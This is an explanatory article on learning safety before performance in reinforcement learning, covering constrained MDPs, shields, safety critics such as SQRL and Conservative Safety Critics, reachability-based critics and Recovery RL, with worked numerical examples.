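# Learning safety before performance in reinforcement learning

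## What it means to learn safety before performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. It suits problems where a good outcome is easy to recognise but hard to produce. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess. Trial and error is riskier outside games, because an error on a road or a factory floor can injure someone. OpenAI's blog post *Safety Gym* (2019) describes a robot arm that is supposed to learn to assemble parts but begins by flailing at random, possibly next to workers.

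One family of methods divides training into two phases. The agent learns to avoid harm in the first and to do its task well in the second. Whether this is a good idea depends a great deal on what "first" means.

### The basic vocabulary

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ of its environment and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now if $\gamma = 0.9$, and about nine tenths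 if $\gamma = 0.99$. A problem of this form, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action, is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

Many algorithms also learn a Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. A network that learns such a function is called a critic. If a signal of harm replaces the reward, the same procedure estimates future harm. This is how a safety critic learns to estimate the chance of a future violation.

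An agent learns online when it acts in the environment and trains on what happens, and offline when it trains on a fixed record of earlier behaviour. Offline learning causes no new accidents, but the agent can't test anything the record leaves out.

### Cost, budgets and prices

Safe reinforcement learning usually adds a second signal, the cost, which marks harmful states or actions. A violation occurs when the agent enters a state that the cost marks as unsafe. The standard way to combine cost with reward is the constrained MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines this as an MDP with several reward functions, one of which sets the objective while the others restrict what policies can do. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost, the problem is to maximise $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$,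 where a person chooses the budget $d$.

The budget applies to an average, so a policy can stay within it and still fail catastrophically on a rare individual run, as Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. Limiting an average or a total is right for some costs. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car, whose total energy use must be less than its battery holds. Other costs need a limit at every step. A robot holding a glass, for example, may let go only above a stable surface, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*. This must hold every time, even if the robot has rarely dropped a glass before.

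To solve a constrained MDP, many algorithms turn the budget into a price. They look for

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d).$$

$\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. During training it rises while the policy is over its budget and falls, though never below zero, while the policy is under it. OpenAI explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine, and if trips pay well enough, the best policy may be to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

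### The safe set and the safety filter

A state can violate no safety constraint and still make a future violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because past a certain point it can no longer stop in time. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

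Oh and colleagues base their definitions on this set. An action is safe in a given state if every next state it could lead to is in the safe set. A safety filter takes each action proposed by the task policy (the policy trained to earn reward) and either passes it or substitutes another. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe. The second condition rules out a filter that keeps the robot safe by always parking it. Real filters violate both conditions, because they pass some unsafe actions (false accepts) and block some safe ones (false rejects).

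### Three senses of "first"

Safety can come first in time, in rank or in authority.

It comes first in time when the agent learns safety in one phase and the task in a later one. It comes first in rank when reward only breaks ties among policies that are equally safe, or safe enough; this is a lexicographic order, named after the way a dictionary looks at a word's second letter only once the first letters match. And it has final authority when, at run time, a filter or some other safety layer can override the task policy. (One common override is a recovery policy, trained only to keep or bring the agent out of danger.)

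A method can have any one of these without the others. Suppose an engineer trains a network to avoid obstacles, then trains it further on task reward alone. The network learned safety first, but nothing in the later training protects what it learned. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list a similar case as an open problem. An agent that moves to a new task with the same safety requirements may forget how to meet them because its objective has changed.

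The same paper also has an example of rank without the other two. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that keeps it, regardless of reward. But the constrained algorithms they compare learn reward and cost together and use no filter.

Conservative Safety Critics, a 2020 method by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, lets safety override performance without learning safety first. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the algorithm trains a safety critic together with the task policy. Whenever the critic's estimate of an action's danger is over a threshold, the algorithm draws another action from the policy until one passes.

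A single method can also combine these senses. Oh and colleagues build a safety filter once, train any task policy behind it, and deploy the two together, which puts safety first in time and in authority. If the filter is perfect, safety also comes first in rank, because training for reward can then select only among safe policies.

### Three policies and four ways to choose

In this invented example, the choice among three policies depends on the rule. Policy A never fails and earns a return of 5, policy B fails on 1% of runs and earns 9, and policy C fails on 5% and earns 10.

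A strict safety ranking picks A, and would pick it if B earned 9,000. A failure budget of 2% excludes C and picks B. Without any regard for safety the choice is C. The remaining rule subtracts a penalty, $w$ times the probability of failure, from the return, and the choice then depends on $w$:

| Policy | Failure rate | Return | Score at $w=10$ | Score at $w=200$ | Score at $w=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
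| A | 0% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1% | 9 | 8.9 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | −15 |

C beats B when $10 - 0.05w > 9 - 0.01w$, which holds for $w$ below 25. B beats A when $9 - 0.01w > 5$, which holds for $w$ below 400. Under the penalty, C is therefore best for $w$ below 25, B for $w$ between 25 and 400, and A for $w$ above 400.

So a penalty can reproduce each of the other choices, provided someone knows where the boundaries are. They are easy to find here because the table lists all three policies, but in a real problem nobody has such a table before training. A safety engineer can tell in advance what a budget of 2% means, but not what a penalty of 200 means.

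If the agent may pick a policy at random at the start of each run, it can follow B three quarters of the time and C one quarter. That mixture fails on exactly 2% of runs, which is within budget, and earns 9.25, which is more than B earns. No fixed penalty makes it score higher than every other policy. At $w = 25$, B, C and every mixture of them score 8.75, even though C alone breaks the budget. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result: for a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs, a stationary reward function (one that stays the same over time) can't express the goal. The Lagrangian method gets around this by letting the penalty change over time.

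### Joint optimisation and the case against it

The usual alternative to putting safety first is to learn safety and performance at the same time. The algorithm subtracts cost, weighted by the multiplier, from reward and trains one policy on the difference. Zhao and colleagues note that soft penalties leave the agent free to explore and that learning can be efficient, but that the policy may be unsafe until training has converged.

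Ray and colleagues built the Safety Gym benchmark to measure such trade-offs. A simulated robot (the simple Point, the wheeled Car or the four-legged Doggo) has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. Entering a hazard zone, knocking a vase or touching a moving "gremlin" adds a cost of 1 per step. The benchmark has 18 environments with constraints and 9 without. Its software link to the physics simulator lost support after 2021, so Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They added new robots, camera-only tasks and tasks for several agents, and ran 16 algorithms on 54 environments.

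In the original experiments, the cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, and the baseline was PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. On average across the 18 constrained environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reduced the cost above the limit to under 3% of plain PPO's and kept 24% of its return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at each update, kept 78% of the return but still exceeded the limit by more than half as much as plain PPO. A low return is not necessarily a failure here, because plain PPO got part of its return by acting unsafely. On the Doggo tasks, however, the Lagrangian version of PPO got a return of essentially zero, although plain PPO could control the same robot well. The results come from three random seeds with hand-tuned settings, and Ray and colleagues warn against treating them as the best each algorithm can do.

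Their reasons for keeping safety separate from reward are mostly reasons against a fixed penalty. No one can calculate before training which penalty will give a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy doesn't account for violations during training. They also expect safety to transfer between tasks better than reward does. A reward for assembling one product tells an agent very little about assembling another, whereas "do not strike a human" applies to both. Safety also tends to have a saturation point, past which reducing the cost further makes nobody meaningfully safer, and a budget can specify that point while a weighted sum can't.

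These arguments support two separate signals, but not yet two separate phases. The Lagrangian algorithms that Ray and colleagues tested, for example, keep the signals separate while training on both together. Ray and colleagues come close to an argument for separate phases when they discuss the limits of their baselines. They note that standard algorithms that learn without a model of the environment or a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them." An agent that first learned about danger in a simulator or from recorded data would need to experience fewer unsafe events while practising the task. What it learned could also be reused. Oh and colleagues observe that one filter can serve any number of task policies, as long as the environment's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

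Critics of constrained reinforcement learning argue that it only moves the problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a mistake there produces an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward would. Ray and colleagues answer that cost functions can be learned from human feedback, as reward functions can. That seems right, but it concedes the critics' main point, that safety still depends on how well the cost is defined. If the safety layer is complete before the task begins, any omission in it affects everything the agent learns next.

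### Shields: safety fixed before learning starts

The clearest forerunner of the two-phase methods involves no learning in its first phase. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a component called a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a coarse model with finitely many states that must allow for everything the real environment might do.

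The algorithm uses these to set up a game in which the environment picks the next observation and the system picks the next action. The system wins if the play never reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the states from which the system can always win, which form the safe set of the abstraction. The shield then permits exactly the actions that lead to a winning state whatever the environment does next.

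The running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while the valve is open and drains at 0 to 1 litres a second. The valve must keep each setting for three seconds, and the tank must neither overflow nor run dry. The shield, computed by solving a game with 602 states, forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because as many as 6 litres could flow in over three seconds while none drains. Within the shield's limits, the agent is free to look for the schedule that uses the least energy, since the shield contains no information about energy use.

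A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's choice when it is unsafe. The second kind works even on a policy that has finished training. If it is used during training, the designer must decide what the agent should learn about an action the shield replaced. The designer can penalize the proposed action or give it the reward that the substitute earned. With the second option, the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, and even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training. It puts safety before performance in both time and authority, but the underlying policy may not become any safer.

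The experiments gave encouraging results on small problems. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car also learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations and left the score about the same. In one grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never earned as much reward as the other agents, which again shows the problem with fixed penalties. The computing times the paper reports for shields are all two seconds or less.

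The method requires the abstraction. If the real environment behaves in a way that the model excludes, the guarantee no longer holds. Alshiekh and colleagues call this need for an approximate model the method's main downside, but argue that it is unavoidable because without one there is no way to tell which actions are safe.

For many robots, nobody has such a model in usable form. Oh and colleagues use the term "safety filter" for a method that works on the original problem, often with continuous states, rather than on a finite abstraction as a shield does. They say that dynamic programming, the exact numerical approach, can compute such a filter only up to about six continuous state dimensions. The Safety Gymnasium tasks have more than 40 observation dimensions and provide no description of the dynamics, so they had to learn an approximate filter from simulated experience.

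## Learning to predict failure before learning the task

An agent without a model from which to compute a shield can still learn from experience which actions lead to failure. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) introduces SQRL (Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning), a two-phase method built around a safety critic that learns to predict this. The paper's premise is that a designer can usually recognise a failure but can't list everything that leads to one. For example, it is easy to see that a robot has fallen, but much harder to specify which combinations of joint angles and speeds will make it fall.

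### From failure labels to forbidden actions

The environment labels each state: $I(s)$ is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 if it isn't. By itself the label is useless as a warning, because it changes only once the robot is on the floor. The critic has to carry it back to the actions that caused the fall, which it does with a recursion:

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]$$

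Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the policy takes there. If $s$ is already a violation, the value is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise the value is $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state and action. In training, the algorithm computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimates and moves the left-hand side towards it. A fall first raises the value of the action just before it, then of the action before that, and so on.

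With $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing. With a smaller $\gamma$, a failure $k$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^k$.

The algorithm then uses a threshold $\epsilon$ to turn the critic into a constraint. It masks the policy by setting the probability of every action with $Q(s,a) > \epsilon$ to zero and rescaling the rest. For example, a policy might run with probability 50%, walk with 30% and stand still with 20%. If only running is over the threshold, the masked policy walks with probability 60% and stands still with 40%.

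The discount matters more than it may seem. If a bridge has three steps, each with a 2% chance of a fall, and solid ground on the far side, the value of the last step is $0.02\gamma$, and the value of each earlier step is $\gamma(0.02 + 0.98\,Q_{\text{next}})$.

| Step | Value with $\gamma = 1$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Second | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| First | 5.9% | 3.0% |

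A 5% threshold keeps the agent off the bridge if $\gamma = 1$ but allows it onto the same bridge if $\gamma = 0.7$. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value stays below 5% however long the bridge is. It is only about 4.5% for an endless bridge, from which the agent is certain to fall.

So a discounted critic doesn't output the probability of failure, which means that a threshold of 5% doesn't correspond to a failure rate of 5%. Srinivasan and colleagues use a default discount of 0.7 and a default threshold of 0.1. If an action makes a fall certain in seven steps, its value is $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$, which is below the threshold, so the action is allowed. They discount to limit how far back a failure affects the values of earlier actions. That is reasonable for a robot that falls because of its last few movements, but much less so for the car from the shielding example, which can no longer avoid going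 over the cliff long before it gets there. They tune the discount and threshold in the first phase, since it would be unsafe to tune them on the real task.

### The two phases of SQRL

The first phase takes place where failure is tolerable, such as in a simulator, on a slow-moving robot or with a person on hand. The training data could also include existing accident records. The agent must fail during this phase, because the critic can't learn to predict failures without examples of them. The agent also learns an easier version of the task. A quadruped, for example, learns to walk slowly before it has to walk fast.

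The task policy trains with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions as well as high reward. Variety helps the safety critic learn because it exposes the agent to many kinds of danger. SQRL also favors actions whose estimated risk is just under the threshold, since these help most in locating the boundary between safe and unsafe.

The critic should estimate how dangerous an action is when the agent behaves cautiously afterwards. Training it on everything the agent has ever done makes it too pessimistic. Suppose a robot stands one step from a ledge. Standing still is harmless, but a half-trained policy may lurch forward a moment later. If falls often follow standing still in the training data, the critic learns to forbid standing still. To avoid this, SQRL runs the masked policy for a few episodes at a time, keeps those episodes in a small separate store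 and trains the critic on them. The critic and the masked policy depend on each other, since the critic restricts the policy's actions and the policy generates the critic's training data, but the two can improve together during the first phase.

The implementation departs from this by drawing the next action $a'$ from the unmasked policy when it computes the right-hand side of the recursion. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that early in training the critic predicts that most actions will fail, so masking with it would reject safe actions that earn reward. Because of this sampling choice, the critic probably still overstates the risk of the masked policy that the agent follows.

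In the second phase, the agent starts from the pre-trained policy and learns the harder task, with the critic constraining it in two ways. Masking controls which actions it executes: the algorithm draws several actions from the policy, discards those above the threshold and picks among the others. The second constraint is a Lagrangian term in the objective, which, leaving out SAC's bonus for variety, becomes

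$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \nu\,(\epsilon - Q(s,a)) \,\right]$$

The multiplier $\nu$ works like the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ in a constrained MDP. It pushes the policy to propose actions that the mask allows. With masking alone, a policy could keep proposing forbidden actions indefinitely, as a shielded agent can.

If every sampled action is above the threshold, the agent takes the least risky of them. In the experiments this was typically an action that steadied the robot and kept it from earning much for the rest of the episode. (Recovery RL, a related method, instead hands control to a separately trained recovery policy.)

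### What the theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent goes through in the second phase keeps its discounted probability of failure within $\epsilon$. The proof rests on four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

1. After the first phase, the critic gives the true failure value for every state and action in its experience.
2. Any action that can lead directly to a violation does so with a probability greater than $\epsilon$.
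3. The first phase covered every state and action that comes up in the second.
4. Every state that isn't itself a violation offers an action that can lead to another such state.

The theorem depends mostly on its second assumption, that every dangerous step carries an immediate risk greater than $\epsilon$ even after discounting. The critic learned how often the pre-trained policy fails, but the policy trained on the new task is different and may follow the same action with riskier ones. Under the assumption, this difference doesn't matter, because the critic flags the dangerous step whatever the policy would do next. However, the assumption excludes the three-step bridge, where each step adds a risk well under the threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't cover small risks that accumulate, although they are a good reason to want a critic that looks ahead.

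The fourth assumption excludes the case where the car is too close to the edge of the cliff to stop, since no action can then prevent the fall. The third is the hardest to meet in practice, because the second phase teaches the agent new behaviour, which tends to lead it into new states. Srinivasan and colleagues list queries outside the critic's training data as a problem for future work.

### Results in three simulated domains

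Plain SAC and the four earlier safety methods all went through the same two stages as SQRL, so practice on an easier task doesn't by itself explain the differences in results.

In the navigation domain, an agent with noisy movements has to reach a goal. The short route crosses a narrow bridge between two lava pits, and the long route goes around both. All the methods learned to reach the goal well, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with falls in about 1% of episodes. The threshold also influenced the route, as the agent consistently went around the pits with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and between them with $\epsilon = 0.2$ over several trials.

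The second domain is a simulated Minitaur, a small quadruped. It learned to move at 0.3 metres per second in the first phase and had to reach 0.4 in the second. During the second phase, the robot fell around 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with unconstrained SAC. A variant kept the speed the same but raised the friction of the feet by 25%, which tests whether the critic still works when the dynamics change. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the method worked there too.

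In the third and hardest task, a five-fingered robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom turns a cube, first by 90 degrees and later by 135. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can be too cautious. A plausible reason is that the coverage assumption holds less well for larger turns, which put the cube in positions that were rare in the first phase. A critic whose estimates are uncertain for those positions may reject movements the task needs.

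They also found that the safety critic made learning in the second phase faster and more stable. SAC's performance dropped sharply several times as it tried out new policies, because some of these were unsafe and a fall ends the episode, along with any further reward. SQRL avoided these drops by exploring mostly among safe behaviours. This advantage depends on safe behaviour also helping the agent earn reward, as it does for a robot that can't walk once it has fallen. In the cube task, safety and reward partly conflicted, and the cautious agent ended up with the lower return. Oh and colleagues have since proved that a sufficiently permissive filter need not reduce performance in the long run, but nothing guarantees that a learned critic is permissive enough.

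### Overestimating risk on purpose

Not everyone has a place where failure is tolerable. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, start without one and train the critic alongside the policy, on the task itself. Such a critic is least reliable at the beginning, when the agent needs it most. Their remedy is to make it err towards caution by minimising

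$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\right]$$

The squared error is the ordinary training loss, and its target comes from the same kind of recursion as in SQRL. The first part, which is new, lowers the estimated risk of actions in the data and raises the risk of actions the current policy would choose. Where these actions are the same, the two changes cancel out. The estimate rises most for actions that the policy is now likely to choose but has seldom tried, where the critic has the least data to learn from. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

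The threshold for actions changes during training. If $\chi$ is the failure probability that the designer will accept per episode, the threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between $\chi$ and the failure rate in the previous round. For $\chi = 3\%$, a previous failure rate of 1% and $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is 0.0002. If the previous failure rate exceeded $\chi$, the threshold is negative and no action can pass. In the practical version that Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the agent draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, whether or not any passes.

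They prove a bound on the failure probability of each new policy. Let $L = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the discount lets the critic look. With high probability,

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \chi + \zeta - L\Delta + \gamma L^2 \epsilon_C \sqrt{2\delta}$$

$\zeta$ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of episodes, and $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates risk. The last term accounts for the change in policy. $\delta$ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and $\epsilon_C$, which is at most 2, measures how much the new policy's actions can differ in risk from the average. Smaller updates and a larger overestimate of risk both lower the bound, and with a large enough $\alpha$ it falls to $\chi$ or below.

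However, the bound can be far too loose to use numerically. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, which are common values in reinforcement learning but not necessarily the paper's, the last term can be as large as 2,800, while a bound on a probability is informative only below 1. Canceling that term would require a $\Delta$ of about 28, but the critic's estimates can't exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for showing which quantities lower the bound and which raise it.

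The convergence result concerns the task. After $T$ updates, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return is at most

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(L^2 + \frac{\log n}{\eta} + \frac{K\Lambda}{\eta}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of actions, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\Lambda$ the sum of the Lagrange multipliers over all $T$ updates. The first two terms also apply to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the third is the cost of the constraint. A stricter $\chi$ makes $K$ larger and learning slower. Bharadhwaj and colleagues argue that this cost fades with training as the other two terms do, because the multiplier falls and $\Lambda$ is therefore bounded. That needs more than a falling multiplier. If the multiplier settles at some positive level, $\Lambda$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the cost stops fading.

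A third theorem bounds the total number of failures during training. If the designer tightens $\chi$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, the total grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is now the number of steps of experience. Quadrupling the amount of training therefore at most doubles the bound on failures.

The experiments covered five simulated tasks: two kinds of navigation among traps, two in which a robot arm pushes a block, and a walking quadruped. The failure rate during training was up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and the task reward was similar or better. Stricter limits reduced failures and slowed the rise in reward, as the theory predicts. But even with $\chi = 0$ the agent failed quite a few times, and its average failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the chosen limits. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors early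 in training, and note that zero failures is impossible when the agent can learn what is unsafe only by failing. SQRL moves these early failures to a setting where they do no harm. Walking was too hard to learn from scratch, so the quadruped also had a kind of first phase, in that its training started from a controller that could already keep it standing.

### The worst margin instead of a probability

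A binary label makes no distinction between missing a wall by a centimetre and missing it by ten metres. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, starts from a safety margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in states that count as failures. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from there on if it acts as safely as possible. States with a value of zero or more make up the safe set. For an environment without randomness, the definition gives

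$$V(s) = \min\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}$$

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present one and the worst one still to come. This gives a correct equation for $V$, but the equation doesn't determine $V$. If a parked robot has a margin of 1 and will stay where it is, its value has to satisfy $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which holds for any number up to 1, including negative ones. A learning algorithm that starts from a wrong guess may never correct it. The failure recursion has the same defect for $\gamma = 1$, where the parked robot's equation is $Q = Q$. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) makes the general point that the update rule for safety critics lacks the properties that give ordinary Q-learning a single answer to converge to.

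Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this with a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\{\,g(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\}$$

The quantity $1-\gamma$ can be thought of as the chance that the episode ends now, with the present margin as the final score. The update is now a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the gap between any two guesses to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to one solution, which is 1 for the parked robot. The change made standard reinforcement learning algorithms usable for this kind of safety analysis. Fisac and colleagues checked the results of Q-learning against exact solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions, far more than dynamic programming can handle.

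Whereas SQRL's critic accumulates a probability, this critic keeps a minimum, and its natural threshold is zero. Because it takes the maximum over actions, it estimates what the safest policy could achieve. Its value therefore doesn't depend on the task or on the policy that collected the data, which makes it well suited to a separate first phase.

The discount can still make the critic's value wrong. Suppose a car can no longer stop, and its margins over the next steps are 2, 1 and then −1, where it stays. Its true value is −1 from the start. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value one step before the crash is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the value two steps before is $0.3 \times 2 - 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.32$. The critic therefore classifies the car as safe although it is bound to crash, for much the same reason that the other critic lets an agent onto an endless bridge. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value two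 steps before the crash is about −0.95, which has the right sign and is close to the true value.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the discounted solution as a good but inexact approximation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on the approximation approaching the original as $\gamma$ goes to 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions achieve contraction by changing the meaning of reachability, and proposes a different update that preserves the boundary of the reachable set. In its numerical tests, that boundary agreed with the exact solution.

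Whether a margin is better than a probability depends on the problem. A margin requires a measure of distance to danger, and Bharadhwaj and colleagues object that Fisac and colleagues assume one is available. A robot that can only detect that it has fallen doesn't have one. The two kinds of critic also treat chance differently, because robust versions of reachability assume that an adversary picks the disturbances. If the 2% risk on the bridge comes from gusts of wind, such a critic is computed as if a gust came at every step, so it rules out the bridge however short it is. That much caution may be right for a passenger aircraft but excessive for a vacuum cleaner.

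### Critics that learn alongside the policy

The usual way to apply reachability is to learn the filter in advance and have it intercept unsafe actions later. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, including Fisac, criticise this arrangement in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026). The filter acts only near the boundary of the safe set, so a task policy that doesn't account for safety keeps moving towards the boundary and the filter has to correct it repeatedly, which makes the motion jerky. Their alternative caps the task value at the discounted safety value, so once an action's task value reaches the cap, more expected reward doesn't make the action look better.

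The safety critic estimates the margin of the current policy. The two learn together, with the critic updating on a faster timescale so that it can keep up. Rao and colleagues prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions. In experiments with neural networks on continuous control tasks, they report near-zero violations at test time, which does not establish safety during training.

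*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz), also from October 2026, returns to predicting failure from binary labels but drops the recursion. Its critic estimates whether a walking robot will stay up for the next $H$ steps. After an episode ends, the algorithm can label each moment by whether a fall came within $H$ steps, so the critic can learn as an ordinary classifier. A fixed horizon is easier to interpret than a discount. On the three-step bridge, a one-step horizon gives a risk of 2%, and a three-step horizon the full 5.9%.

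This critic also learns alongside the policy, not before it. In each round, the robot walks with the safety filter on, and the algorithm labels the new data, updates the critic, and then updates the policy. As the policy improves, falls become rare, and the critic could lose its ability to recognize them. Ju and colleagues therefore keep safe and unsafe examples in separate stores and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one. They also train five critics and give more weight to the pessimistic ones.

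The filter moves the proposed action in the direction that raises predicted safety fastest, just far enough to satisfy a condition on how quickly safety may fall. SQRL instead resamples actions. The filter corrects less when the five critics disagree, which is surprising for a safety device, although the effect is small at the published settings. An extra loss term trains the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones, which is also the purpose of SQRL's Lagrangian term.

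Ju and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree Go2 quadruped on flat ground and tested it with random errors in its actions and sudden pushes, on flat and uneven terrain. A policy trained with PPO and no filter collapsed quickly under the action errors. An older type of filter, which looks only one step ahead, helped, but the new one did best overall. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second (although the list of settings gives 5). With a horizon of one step, the filter reacted too late. With 50, the critic was harder to train and could become so cautious that reward and success fell.

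Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, a predictor that triggers a protective policy when a humanoid robot is about to fall. On flat ground, the new critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a fall, against 12 for SafeFall. It classified 8% of unsafe episodes as safe, against 17% for SafeFall, but raised false alarms in 7% of safe episodes, against 2%. These error rates need some caution, because the new critic's would imply an accuracy above 90%, while the reported accuracy of both predictors is only about 62%. All the tests were in simulation, and Ju and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the critic on data from real robots next.

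## Learning a policy that returns the agent to safety

A safety critic can rule out an action without supplying a better one. If a robot is heading for a wall, for example, SQRL can choose braking only if the task policy proposes it. Several methods therefore train a second policy to return the agent to safety. They differ mainly in how much they train this policy before the agent starts on its task.

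### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it knocks the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can go on learning. The paper's algorithm trains one policy only to do the task and a separate recovery policy only to keep the robot safe.

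The first phase needs examples of violations, but no successes at the task. For navigation, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task with blocks, they guided a gripper towards a block and added random noise to its movements once it was close, so that it was likely to topple something. They then trained a safety critic on these examples, using the same recursion as SQRL, and a recovery policy to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk.

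The recovery policy comes in two versions. The model-free version is a network that outputs an action directly and is trained to lower the critic's estimate. The model-based version learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. It then compares many sequences of 5 to 15 actions and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total risk.

In the second phase, each step goes as follows:

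1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The critic estimates the risk of that action.
3. If the estimate is at most $\epsilon$, the agent executes the action. Otherwise it executes one from the recovery policy.
4. The algorithm updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic on the result.

The task policy regains control as soon as one of its proposed actions passes the safety check. Some earlier methods trained a policy to return the agent to its starting position, which can be slow or impossible. Recovery RL only has to get the agent to a nearby state that is safe enough.

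The discount and the threshold determine how early the recovery policy takes over. In the maze, the discount is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. A collision that is certain in two steps has a risk of $0.5^2 = 0.25$, and one that is certain in three steps has a risk of 0.125. Only the first exceeds the threshold, so the recovery policy has at most two steps to prevent a collision. In the simpler of the two block tasks, model-based recovery uses a discount of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, which gives it at most six steps.

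### Crediting the action the task policy proposed

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL uses the proposed action and the executed action for different purposes. Suppose the task policy proposes "forward" at the edge of a table and the recovery policy moves the robot back. For the critic and the recovery policy, the algorithm records that moving back led to the robot's new position, which is what physically happened, but for the task policy it records that "forward" led there.

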